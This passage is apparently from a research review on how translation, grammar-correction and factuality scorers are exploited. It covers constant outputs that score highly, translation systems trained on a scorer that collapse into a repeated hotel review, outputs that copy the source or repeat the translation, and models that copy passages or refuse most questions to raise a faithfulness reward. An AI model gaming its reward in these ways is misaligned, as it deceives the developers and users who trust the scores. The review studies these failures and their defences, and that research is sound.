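Core drops any claim that follows from a statement on the list, because such a claim has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. From the rest, Core picks the set with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes repetitions and paraphrases. It also handles a model that hedges by listing every possibility. Splitting "The coin lands heads and tails" into two claims would score 50 per cent, since one must be true, but Core keeps the combined claim, which is false.

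The remedy clearly works on the texts that Jiang and colleagues designed it to stop, but they don't claim that it stops all others. It also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. The researchers had no human ratings to show whether the lower score is more accurate.

The trivial biographies are more like the job sentence than the weather sentence. "Biden is a human" is about the right person and passes the check against the source. A remark about the weather would presumably fail that check, because nothing on Biden's Wikipedia page supports it. So checking an output against its source isn't enough if the output can pass without doing the task.

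### Would anyone submit such a system?

A developer acting in good faith probably wouldn't build a system that returns unrelated sentences, because they want a correction tool to correct text. Anyone who opened the weather system's output file would disqualify it at once. The ten ordinary systems in the comparison were all real attempts at correction, and nothing in the results suggests that any of them returned unrelated sentences. The searches prove that high-scoring unrelated outputs exist, but not that any system produces them unprompted, or how often.

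Goto and colleagues worry about dishonest submissions. They handled their findings like a software vulnerability, notifying the scorers' developers in August 2025 and waiting at least 30 days before publishing. The idea came from a workshop at a Japanese conference where participants discussed how to game such scorers, so some people do try to game them, even if only for research.

In factuality scoring, uninformative outputs arise without any search. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They call a sentence vacuous if an automatic checker accepts it as supported when the checker is given only the question instead of the passages. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous as an answer to a question about a song. On one set of questions, 21.5 per cent of the sentences from Qwen3.5-9B were vacuous before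 any training on the factuality score. These sentences are on topic, though, so the figure doesn't measure how often a system would respond to a learner with an unrelated statement about the weather.

The objection is also wrong that a person has to submit the output. A program that picks whichever candidate scores highest is already running a search, even if nobody intends harm. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, used a grammar-correction scorer in this way. They trained RM-EVAL, which reads both source and output, on human preferences from SEEDA. It agreed with people on 84 per cent of sentence pairs, compared with 76 per cent for SOME. They then used it to steer a small language model as it wrote corrections. At each step the model proposed several continuations, and the program chose one by combining the model's probability with RM-EVAL's score.

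The best steering method raised the average RM-EVAL score from 3.02 to 3.53, and GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, preferred the steered corrections to the unsteered ones 64 per cent of the time. The language model generated all the candidates, and a model trained to follow instructions is unlikely to generate something unrelated, such as a remark about the weather. This search was therefore far narrower than one through a million unrelated sentences.

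But Wu and colleagues did not test how RM-EVAL scores an unrelated sentence. They consider it crucial that both outputs in a training pair be valid corrections of the same source. This makes sense for learning which corrections people prefer, but it leaves unrelated outputs out of RM-EVAL's training data. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) also train their scorer on pairs of attempts at the same source, although they say the central challenge is judging whether a fluent output is justified as a correction of its source.

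## Training and choosing outputs to raise the score

The risk in keeping the highest-scoring output grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a system writes $n$ candidates for each source and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If a share $p$ of the candidates exploit a shortcut in the scorer, and such a candidate always wins when there is one, the chance that the program keeps one is

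$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a shortcut turns up in one candidate in a thousand, the chance that at least one candidate contains it is 1.6 per cent with 16 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. A fault too rare to notice in ordinary outputs can therefore appear in most of the outputs selected for their high scores.

The formula assumes that candidates are independent draws with the same $p$ for every source. Suppose instead that the shortcut appears for only 1 per cent of sources, but in 10 per cent of the candidates for each of those sources. The overall share is still 0.1 per cent, but even with 1,000 candidates per source, the shortcut can't spoil more than 1 per cent of the outputs.

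The formula also assumes that a shortcut candidate beats every ordinary one. "The weather is mild." would do so on SOME, but an unrelated sentence usually wouldn't on CometKiwi, judging by the low average scores it gives random sentences. If only one shortcut candidate in ten scores high enough to win, the chance of choosing one from 1,000 candidates falls from 63 to about 10 per cent.

Selection leaves the system as it was, so $p$ doesn't change. Training on the scores can raise $p$ itself.

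### A hotel review for every source

An early and clear case comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They first trained translation systems in the usual way on human translations, then continued with minimum risk training, using one scorer at a time. This second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(s,r)}\;\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}(s)}P_\theta(h\mid s)\,\Delta(h,r),$$

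where $P_\theta(h\mid s)$ is the probability that a system with weights $\theta$ gives output $h$ for source $s$, and $r$ is the reference. The loss $\Delta$ is small when the scorer gives $h$ a high score. Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so $\mathcal{H}(s)$ contains 12 candidates that the system itself considers likely. Training then moves probability towards the candidates with high scores. Unlike ordinary training, it doesn't push the system to reproduce the reference, which matters only through the score.

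Training an English-to-German translation system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent and lowered its BLEU score by 100 per cent, so its outputs had almost no phrases in common with the references. The most frequent output was a German text praising a hotel's location and staff. The system produced this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386, which together make up 36 per cent of the test set.

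BLEURT compares an output with a reference, but it scores the hotel text highly even against unrelated references: 0.87 for "123", 0.90 for "a", and 0.83 for an English sentence about sunshine. The text resembles the constant outputs that Goto and colleagues found by searching, though it turned up without a search. It is also poor German that says everything twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful", so correct grammar can't explain the score.

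In DEMETR, BLEURT had ranked every good translation above its empty, shuffled or unrelated counterpart. DEMETR included only translations into English, though, and BLEURT also remained reliable in training when the target language was English.

### Where training did not collapse

Yan and colleagues trained systems in six translation directions. The table gives the change in each score as a percentage of its value before the second stage. UniTE is another trained scorer, and the version used here takes the source, the output and the reference as input. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score went from positive to negative.

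| Direction | Trained on BLEURT: BLEURT | Trained on BLEURT: COMET | Trained on BLEURT: BLEU | Trained on COMET: BLEU | Trained on UniTE: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −435.0% | −100.0% | −14.8% | −39.1% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −349.4% | −96.8% | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −8.0% | −51.2% | −12.2% | −19.5% |
| German–English | +0.4% | +2.6% | −1.3% | −5.1% | −9.6% |
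| Chinese–English | +1.7% | +12.0% | −7.1% | −7.1% | −8.8% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | +1.0% | −3.7% | −2.6% | −6.3% |

Training on BLEURT did no obvious harm to translation into English. BLEU fell a little, but COMET rose in all three directions. The English-to-Chinese system collapsed much as the English-to-German one did, while the English-to-Finnish system lost half its BLEU score but only 8 per cent of its COMET score.

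Training on COMET didn't collapse in any of the six translation directions, and BLEURT scores rose slightly in all of them. BLEU scores fell, and Yan and colleagues think this may be because the translations expressed the same meaning in different words. This is plausible for COMET, since scores from meaning-based scorers rose at the same time. It is less convincing for UniTE from English to German, where BLEU fell by 39 per cent and both COMET and BLEURT also fell slightly. The study has no human ratings to test this explanation, but nothing in it suggests that COMET or UniTE has an equivalent of the hotel text.

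Such a text could still exist, because minimum risk training only tries candidates that the translation system proposes, 12 at a time, and would miss a text that COMET rates highly but the system never writes. COMET and UniTE also start from the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that scores from scorers built on the same model tended to rise and fall together, and they acknowledge that their method can't reveal a weakness that all the scorers share.

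The study also tried BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text and isn't trained on human ratings. For the three translation directions out of English, the team used a version that reads only the source and the output, like a QE scorer. BLEU fell by 100 per cent in all three, so reading the source did not prevent the failure. In the German–English system, where BARTScore used the reference, the two most common outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

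### Why a hotel?

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A translation system can easily produce such frequent sentences, even for an unrelated source. They suggest that BLEURT's tolerance for these sentences also comes from its training data, which included translation data and a large amount of artificial data. They blame BARTScore's design, because a scorer based on probability tends to favour text that is easy to generate, and repeated words are very easy to generate.

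The hotel reviews in the training data explain why the system produced a sentence about a hotel, but not why BLEURT scored it highly. The German–English system trained on the same sentence pairs in the opposite direction and didn't collapse, so the frequent sentences can't be enough to cause the collapse by themselves. BLEURT must also score German less reliably than English, at least for text like this.

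The remedy was to bring back information about individual words. Yan and colleagues mixed the minimum risk loss with the ordinary training loss, which penalises the system for giving a low probability to each word of the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores from the trained scorers rose and scores from the others stayed stable. Training on BLEURT together with BERTScore, which compares individual words, also worked. Training on BLEURT together with COMET worked too, although COMET scores whole sentences. This is probably because COMET, unlike BLEURT, doesn't give the hotel text high scores.

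The variety of the outputs confirms that the repair worked. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output frequencies, which is highest when every output is different. The references and the outputs from both combinations of scorers reached the maximum for 3,003 sentences, $\log_2 3003=11.55$. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58, the entropy of $2^{6.58}\approx96$ equally common sentences. However, the mixed loss needs references, and developers often use QE scorers because they have none.

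### QE scorers as rewards

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains translation systems on source sentences alone. For each source, the system generates eight candidates and trains on the one a QE scorer rates highest. The updated system then repeats the cycle.

This is best-of-$n$ selection with the result fed back in. If each round made the system exploit a shortcut exactly as often as the winners did, the share after $k$ rounds would be

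$$1-(1-p)^{8^k}.$$

Starting from 0.1 per cent, the share of shortcut outputs would reach 0.8, 6, 40 and 98 per cent after one to four rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, and a shortcut candidate won't always score highest. But He and colleagues observed the same general pattern, in which outputs with the wrong length or in the wrong language stayed rare through the early and middle stages, then surged.

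In their example, such outputs score higher than a correct translation. The source is a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. COMET-QE gave a correct English translation 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, including "Never drink alone", and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English. The invented rules resemble the dining-car addition in the stress tests.

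With this version of COMET-QE as the reward, He and colleagues tried two systems on two groups of languages. In three of the four settings, the reward kept rising while BLEURT, their main check, fell. The two systems differed most on translation between Ukrainian, Czech and English. NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, fell from 59.4 to 41.4 on BLEURT, while Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, rose from 58.6 to 69.6. The scorer and languages were the same for both, so a scorer's weakness does damage only if the system produces outputs that exploit it.

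He and colleagues then disqualified every candidate in the wrong language or with an implausible length. NLLB now reached 65.9 on BLEURT. Professional translators compared Llama 2 before and after training with these checks, and rated the trained version as good or better in 92.5 per cent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese to English. Because those figures include ties, they are better evidence that training did no harm than that it helped.

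Neither check would reject a remark about the weather, because it would be in the right language and could easily have the right length. He et al. acknowledge that hallucinations are hard to identify and that their method doesn't deal with them.

### MetricX and the wrong language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had similar problems with a newer scorer, the QE version of MetricX-24. They wanted better translation for languages with few human translations, so they too trained on source sentences alone, with the scorer as the reward. For each source sentence, the model wrote eight outputs, and training made those above the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

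In one example, the source is an English sentence about making gymnastics safe, and the task is to translate it into Chinese. The table gives MetricX's error scores, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst.

| Output | Error score |
|---|---|
| Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end | 2.05 |
| Korean translation | 2.36 |
| Chinese translation, a label, then the same translation again | 2.91 |
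| English paraphrase | 3.08 |

Repeating the translation exploits how MetricX-24 reads its input. The scorer accepts a translation with or without a reference, and reads the translation and any reference as one piece of text. If the output contains the translation twice, the scorer can treat the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. A model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat its translation every time. Liu and colleagues didn't see this in models with 8 billion parameters.

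A larger model, LLaMAX, learned a different way to raise the score. The next table compares versions of it that Liu and colleagues trained with different rewards. spBLEU is a form of BLEU that works on word fragments. The table shows its average over translations from a set of representative languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 |
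| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 |
| MetricX, language check and word check | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | |

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that training on QE scores can lead a model to just repeat the source, and that a QE scorer gives this copy a perfect score. They don't report how often LLaMAX copied the source. Such copies would count among the outputs in the wrong language.

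A copy of the source keeps the meaning but isn't a translation, which is the opposite fault to the hotel text. Liu and colleagues list no failures in which the output is a sentence on another subject. One possible reason is that MetricX-24's training data included artificial examples of unrelated translations, but no experiment here isolates the effect of those examples.

The language check gives any output in the wrong language a reward of −25. It fixed the most obvious problem, but the outputs were still too long and spBLEU was lower than before training. The word check deals with added and missing text. It uses a multilingual model to link source words to output words with similar meanings. With $a$ linked pairs, and $|s|$ and $|h|$ now counting words, its score is

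$$\frac{2a}{|s|+|h|},$$

and the total reward is 20 times this score minus the MetricX error score. Suppose a ten-word source has a perfect ten-word translation, with every word linked. Ten invented words at the end would cut the word score from 1 to 0.67 and cost 6.7 points of reward.

The word check should also penalise an unrelated sentence, since few of its words have a counterpart in the source, but it links words by relative similarity. For each word, the method scales the similarities with all the words in the other text so that they add up to 1, and it links two words if the value is above 0.001 in both directions. In texts of ordinary length, the closest pair always passes, however little the two words have in common. An unrelated sentence's score would therefore have to be measured, and Liu and colleagues don't report it.

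Increasing the weight on the word check from 0 to 20 raised spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but made the MetricX and xCOMET scores slightly worse. At a weight of 25, all three scores got worse. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because training on a neural scorer might have inflated the MetricX and xCOMET scores.

The full method also did well on outside checks. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model that had no part in the training, rated LLaMAX's translations against references in about 1,400 language directions. The average rating rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100 after training. Human annotators compared translations from before and after training in two directions. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42 per cent of cases, called 34 per cent ties and preferred the original in 24 per cent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51, 39 and 10 per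 cent. Training on a QE scorer can therefore improve translation if other checks cover the scorer's known weaknesses.

### Copying under faithfulness rewards

In October 2026, Pham and colleagues reported a related failure in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that an automatic checker finds supported by the passages. A sentence copied from the passages will almost always pass. If a share $\rho$ of the sentences are copies, and the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the others, the reward is

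$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Suppose the checker accepts 95 per cent of copied sentences and 80 per cent of the model's own sentences. Raising the copied share, $\rho$, from 0.4 to 0.7 lifts the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, using the same group comparison as Liu and colleagues. They then tried two common defences: penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and subtracting points for copying. Exact match measures how often the answer contains the expected short answers.

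| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length in words | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With penalty for change | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

When trained on the reward alone, the model nearly reached the maximum score by copying short passages and writing little else. A penalty for copying stopped that, but the model then declined to answer most questions. These refusals must have scored well, because an average reward of 92.0 requires them to have averaged at least about 88, even if every other answer earned full marks. Refusals are also nearly constant outputs, since much the same sentence works for any question.

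The training method contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. Among the sentences in the original model's answers that training moved up or down, it pushed up copied sentences (72.0 per cent) almost as often as sentences that the model had written itself and the passages supported (75.5 per cent).

Pham and colleagues therefore gave credit to each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and the checker wouldn't accept it from the question alone. On average over five sets of questions, copying by Qwen3.5-9B fell from 28.1 to 22.2 per cent, and refusals fell from 4.9 to 0.2 per cent. The number of supported sentences the model wrote itself rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Human annotators found 33.2 per cent of a Llama model's sentences unsupported before this training and 24.8 per cent after.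 However, the copying test detects only identical words, so a close paraphrase counts as original.

### Choosing and judging with the same scorer

In the NLLB experiment, COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell by 18 points, so a developer who checked only COMET would have reported an improvement. He et al. suggest that COMET and COMET-QE are similar enough that both overrate translations in the wrong language.

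Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. Normally, the output $h(s)$ doesn't depend on the scorer $f$, and its score is $f(s,h(s))$. When the scorer is used to select outputs or train the system, the output also depends on $f$, and the score becomes $f(s,h(s;f))$. Part of any gain in score may then come from the scorer's errors.

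They tested this with minimum Bayes risk decoding, a common way to choose among candidates. The program scores each candidate against the others as references and keeps the one with the highest average score. An unrelated candidate should score low, because most of the others are real attempts to translate the source. The hotel text would be an exception with BLEURT, because it scores well against any reference.

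The system, Tower-v2-7B, generated 20 candidates for each source. The table gives results for English-to-Chinese translation. chrF measures overlap in short strings of characters.

| Selection by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

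Each scorer gave its highest score to the outputs it had selected. By an existing rule of thumb, COMET's gain of 1.16 points would mean that people prefer the new outputs more than 90 per cent of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that an overestimate when COMET was also used to choose the outputs. The lower chrF and BLEU scores don't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

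Pombal and colleagues first compared individual sentences translated by a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower and by the smaller one, without selection. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 per cent of sentences. They then compared the smaller model's outputs with and without selection by COMET. Agreement fell to about 63 per cent, and sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Comparisons with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion.

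These inflated scores were for ordinary translations, not unrelated sentences, and the search covered only 20 candidates. But the result affects how developers should check for any shortcut. They are usually advised to evaluate outputs with a different scorer from the one used to select them. Selection by BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less strongly, because trained scorers tend to learn from similar data and share designs. Language-model judges had the same problem. When a judge called Prometheus was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores both fell.

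*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions than most studies by using CometKiwi only to choose among candidates and evaluating the results with several other, reference-based scorers and, for English–Japanese, human ratings. The human ratings are the most valuable of these checks because several of the other scorers are trained models that may share CometKiwi's errors.

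Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores without human help. Their method learns to predict COMET from other scorers on outputs that no scorer selected, then replaces the real COMET score with the prediction. On data from the 2024 WMT contest, agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.8278 for the corrected scores and 0.8277 for plain COMET. Among the strongest systems, it was 0.685 for the corrected scores and 0.678 for plain COMET. One likely reason the gain is so small is that selection by COMET distorts the other scorers too, so the correction starts from biased scores.

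## Scorers as data filters and in system rankings

Developers also use quality scorers to clean training data. They collect sentence pairs from the web or from a translation system, score every pair, and train only on the pairs that score well. Unlike best-of-$n$ selection or training on the score, filtering involves no search for outputs that exploit the scorer. A correct but unrelated sentence such as "The weather is mild." does harm only if the collected data already pairs it with the wrong source, so the damage depends on how many such pairs the data contains.

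Suppose a filter keeps a share $k_g$ of the good pairs and a share $k_m$ of the fluent but mismatched ones. If mismatches make up a share $q$ of the pool, their share after filtering is

$$q'=\frac{k_m\,q}{k_m\,q+k_g\,(1-q)}.$$

Suppose a filter keeps 90 per cent of good pairs and 30 per cent of mismatched ones. After filtering, a pool that started with 20 per cent mismatches has $0.06/0.78$, or 7.7 per cent, and a pool that started with 60 per cent has $0.18/0.54$, or 33 per cent. The filter cuts the number of mismatched pairs per good pair to a third in both cases, but the second pool still contains many mismatches.

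### Filtering translation data with QE

*There's no Data Like Better Data* (Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) used QE scores to discard half the training data for translation between English and each of German, Japanese and Chinese. It compared two QE scorers, CometKiwi and the paper's own BLEURTQE, with Bicleaner, a tool that predicts whether two sentences are translations of each other. For English to German, training on all the data gave a COMET score of 81.8 on the 2023 test set, and training on a random half gave 80.8. Training on the highest-scoring half gave 82.2 with Bicleaner, 82.9 with CometKiwi and 83.5 with BLEURTQE.

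The data had already been cleaned, so these gains don't show how well QE filters noisy data. Peter and colleagues tested that separately by mixing good English–German pairs with an equal number of artificially spoiled ones and keeping the better-scoring half. The table gives the percentage of spoiled pairs that each filter kept. A random filter would keep 50 per cent.

| Kind of spoiled pair | BLEURTQE | Bicleaner |
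|---|---|---|
| Translation of a different sentence | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Translation with its words reordered | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Translation with part cut off | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| Source with part cut off, so the translation says too much | 35.2 | 13.9 |
| Wrong language pair | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Untranslated copies (two versions) | 47.6 and 63.8 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

BLEURTQE rejected most unrelated sentences, so it must have used the source. It was close to useless at detecting text in the wrong language, and it scored one kind of untranslated copy higher than real translations. It also failed to detect added content far more often than omitted content, as other scorers did in the stress tests.

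In the test with unrelated sentences, half the pool was good and the filter kept half, so BLEURTQE must have kept 91.9 per cent of the good pairs. At these rates, filtering would reduce mismatches from 20 to 2.2 per cent in one pool and from 60 to 11.7 per cent in the other. These results are much better than the invented filter's, but they assume a well-placed threshold. Developers who keep the best half of a pool with 60 per cent mismatches will end up with at least 20 per cent mismatches, even with a perfect scorer, because only 40 per cent of the pool is good.

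QE was better than Bicleaner at removing pairs that are nearly translations. Bicleaner kept "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" paired with a German line about flights from Tallinn to Friedrichshafen, and a promise of daily updates on Hong Kong offices paired with a German promise of updates on the Austrian market. BLEURTQE discarded both pairs. It also discarded many Bible verses, probably because of their archaic language. Peter and colleagues conclude that raw web data still needs a conventional noise filter before QE.

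### Checking for a match first

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, by Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, proposes a similar two-part method for thousands of language pairs. The first component checks whether the two sentences express the same content (parallelism). It uses an embedding model, as IMPARA's similarity filter does, but compares sentences across languages. It accepts a pair if the cosine similarity reaches a threshold $\tau_d$, where $d$ is the translation direction. The second component is a QE scorer with its own threshold, $\gamma_d$.

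Both thresholds vary by direction because equally good pairs get very different scores in different languages. Ibrahim and colleagues ran nine scorers on professional translations in 41,412 directions. In 18.3 per cent of the directions, even the highest-scoring one averaged below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a universal threshold of 0.5 would probably discard many good translations there. The researchers propose benchmarking the scorers in each direction, choosing one, and deriving the threshold from its scores. No human judgments confirm that the resulting thresholds are correct.

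The study doesn't show whether QE alone let mismatched pairs through, because its QE scorers rated only good translations. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't run the two components in sequence or train a translation system on the filtered data.

In the embedding benchmark, models had to pick the correct translation out of all the sentences in the target language, and the best model nearly always ranked it at or near the top. The QE benchmark contains no wrong translations, and its simplest selection rule takes the scorer with the highest average, so a scorer that gave full marks to every pair would win in every direction. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a high average doesn't guarantee a scorer will reject poor translations. Shuffling the translations and scoring them again would have tested this.

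One of their results is somewhat concerning. The scorers gave good translations higher scores when the scorer's documentation listed only the target language as supported than when it listed only the source language. For ReMedy, a scorer trained on human preferences, the averages were 0.723 and 0.517, respectively. We would expect this if the score depends heavily on how well the translation reads, though documented support is only a rough guide to which languages a model can process.

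A separate similarity check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the QE scorer. If it keeps 95 per cent of good pairs and 5 per cent of mismatched ones, it would lower the share of mismatches in the pool from 60 per cent to 7.3 per cent. The hypothetical QE filter would then lower it to 2.6 per cent. If both models wrongly accept the same pairs, the QE filter would remove far fewer of the remaining mismatches.

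### Unrelated translations that nobody asked for

Translation systems sometimes produce unrelated outputs without any search or reward. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained an ordinary German–English system and ran it on about 1.3 million clean sentences unseen in training. They used ten detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations. Professional translators reviewed these and labelled 118 "fully detached", meaning they had no content from the source. The system translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and marvelling at the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

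These are real examples like the weather sentence. The fully detached translations included only 44 different texts. Four were exact copies of training sentences, but others contained long stretches that were common in the training data.

The 118 cases amount to about one in 11,000 translations, which is a minimum because the translators labelled only a selection. Rates also differ widely between systems. Guerreiro and colleagues, in their xCOMET paper, cite five hallucinations in more than 100,000 translations by a Microsoft system, but rates well above 10 per cent for some languages with less training data. Not all of these would be fully detached, but a pool of machine translations into or out of such a language could plausibly start with a large share of bad pairs.

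COMET-QE missed almost all of the fully detached translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins also used it as a second check on translations flagged by another method, and this lost nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations the other method had found. They suggest the same cause as the low-variation argument, that the training data for QE scorers rarely includes such bad translations.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, compared more detectors on the same translations. Some look inside the translation system. Confidence is the average log-probability that the system gave to each word it wrote,

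$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(y_k\mid y_{<k},x),$$

where $x$ is the source and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the pieces of the translation. ALTI estimates how much of each word came from the source and how much from the words already written. Other detectors use outside models. LaBSE and LASER compare sentence vectors across languages, and XNLI estimates whether source and translation each imply the other.

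The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) and precision for detecting fully detached translations. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a fully detached translation as more suspicious than another translation; guessing would score 50 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are fully detached when the detector flags enough to catch 90 per cent of the fully detached ones.

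| Detector | Uses | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | source and translation | 66.1% | 6.0% |
| COMET | source, translation and reference | 87.7% | 12.6% |
| LASER | sentence similarity | 91.2% | 20.8% |
| Confidence | the translation system | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| XNLI | implication in both directions | 98.7% | 60.4% |
| ALTI | the translation system | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | sentence similarity | 98.5% | 70.3% |

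To find about 106 of the 118 cases, a person would have to read about 1,770 translations flagged by COMET-QE, more than half the set, but only about 150 flagged by LaBSE. COMET-QE's precision of 6.0 per cent is only slightly better than the 3.5 per cent or so from picking translations at random.

This is a harder test than comparing unrelated sentences with good translations, because about a third of the set has other errors. A scorer may give a detached translation a low score but still not rank it below translations with less serious errors. Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE has the opposite weakness of missing most ordinary translation errors, so it can't replace a quality scorer.

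COMET-QE was still useful for choosing replacement translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 translations with low confidence, had the system generate ten alternatives for each, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent. For most hallucinations, the alternatives included a good translation. Comparing translations of one source is also closer to what COMET-QE learned to do than setting a cut-off across unrelated sources.

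### Newer scorers and newer faults

Later QE scorers do better on the same German–English translations. For fully detached translations, Guerreiro and colleagues report an AUC of 83.4 per cent for the largest CometKiwi and 95.9 per cent for the largest xCOMET without a reference, still slightly below LaBSE's 98.5 per cent. xCOMET's artificial training examples may explain much of its lead over CometKiwi.

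All these figures come from one language pair and one rather old system. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) collected human labels for 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single pair mostly didn't hold across them. The detectors in the table may therefore rank differently for other languages.

Similarity is still a popular signal. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to find hallucinations. This scorer predicts how similar the source and translation are in meaning, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. Translations that score below a threshold become examples of what the language model should avoid.

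Language models make subtler additions than older translation systems. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports that the in-house QE scorer at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, labelled some translations "Good" although they contained fluent text with no basis in the source. In one Dutch translation, "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's program. LaBSE could not reliably detect small additions like this because nearly all of the meaning still matched the source.

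Vasileva and Sim also found fully detached outputs in data from the 2024 WMT contest. Many were refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with swear words. Like the refusals that Pham and colleagues saw in training, these are nearly the same for every input. In current systems, refusals are probably the most common outputs similar to the weather sentence.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a detector for Sinhala–English translation on English sentences with artificial changes such as swapped names, wrong numbers and antonyms. They then checked whether it used the source. Its AUC was 97.0 per cent with the right source but fell to chance with a shuffled source or none.

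This rules out a detector that works from the English alone, which is more than most developers of QE scorers have shown. It doesn't prove that the detector recognises unrelated sentences. Shuffling the sources mismatches the unaltered translations too, so a perfect detector would flag everything and its AUC would also fall to chance. A detector that broke down and answered at random would have the same AUC. The share of shuffled pairs that the detector flagged would distinguish the two cases.

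Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also doubt that confidence is a safe signal for languages with little data. A system that models English well but Sinhala poorly can assign high confidence to a likely English sentence that has little to do with the source. Across eight translation systems, the correlation between confidence and their detector's score ranged from −0.10 to −0.44, so the two signals overlap only partly.

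### The WMT25 ranking

The organisers of the WMT contest also use scores to rank translation systems. Their paper, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), warns that this automatic ranking may favour systems that use QE or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among candidate translations. This is the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues measured.

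For most language pairs, the ranking combines five scorers: CometKiwi without a reference, MetricX-24 and xCOMET with one, and two prompted language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For a system's average score $x$ on one scorer, the organisers compute

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{Q_{100}-Q_{25}},$$

where $Q_{100}$ is the best system's score and $Q_{25}$ is the score at the 25th percentile. They average the five values of $z$ with equal weight and rescale the result so that the best system gets 1.

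Combining different kinds of scorer should reduce the bias, but three of the five scorers are trained and tend to agree with each other. Kocmi and colleagues add that some teams used the prompted-judge method itself as a reward.

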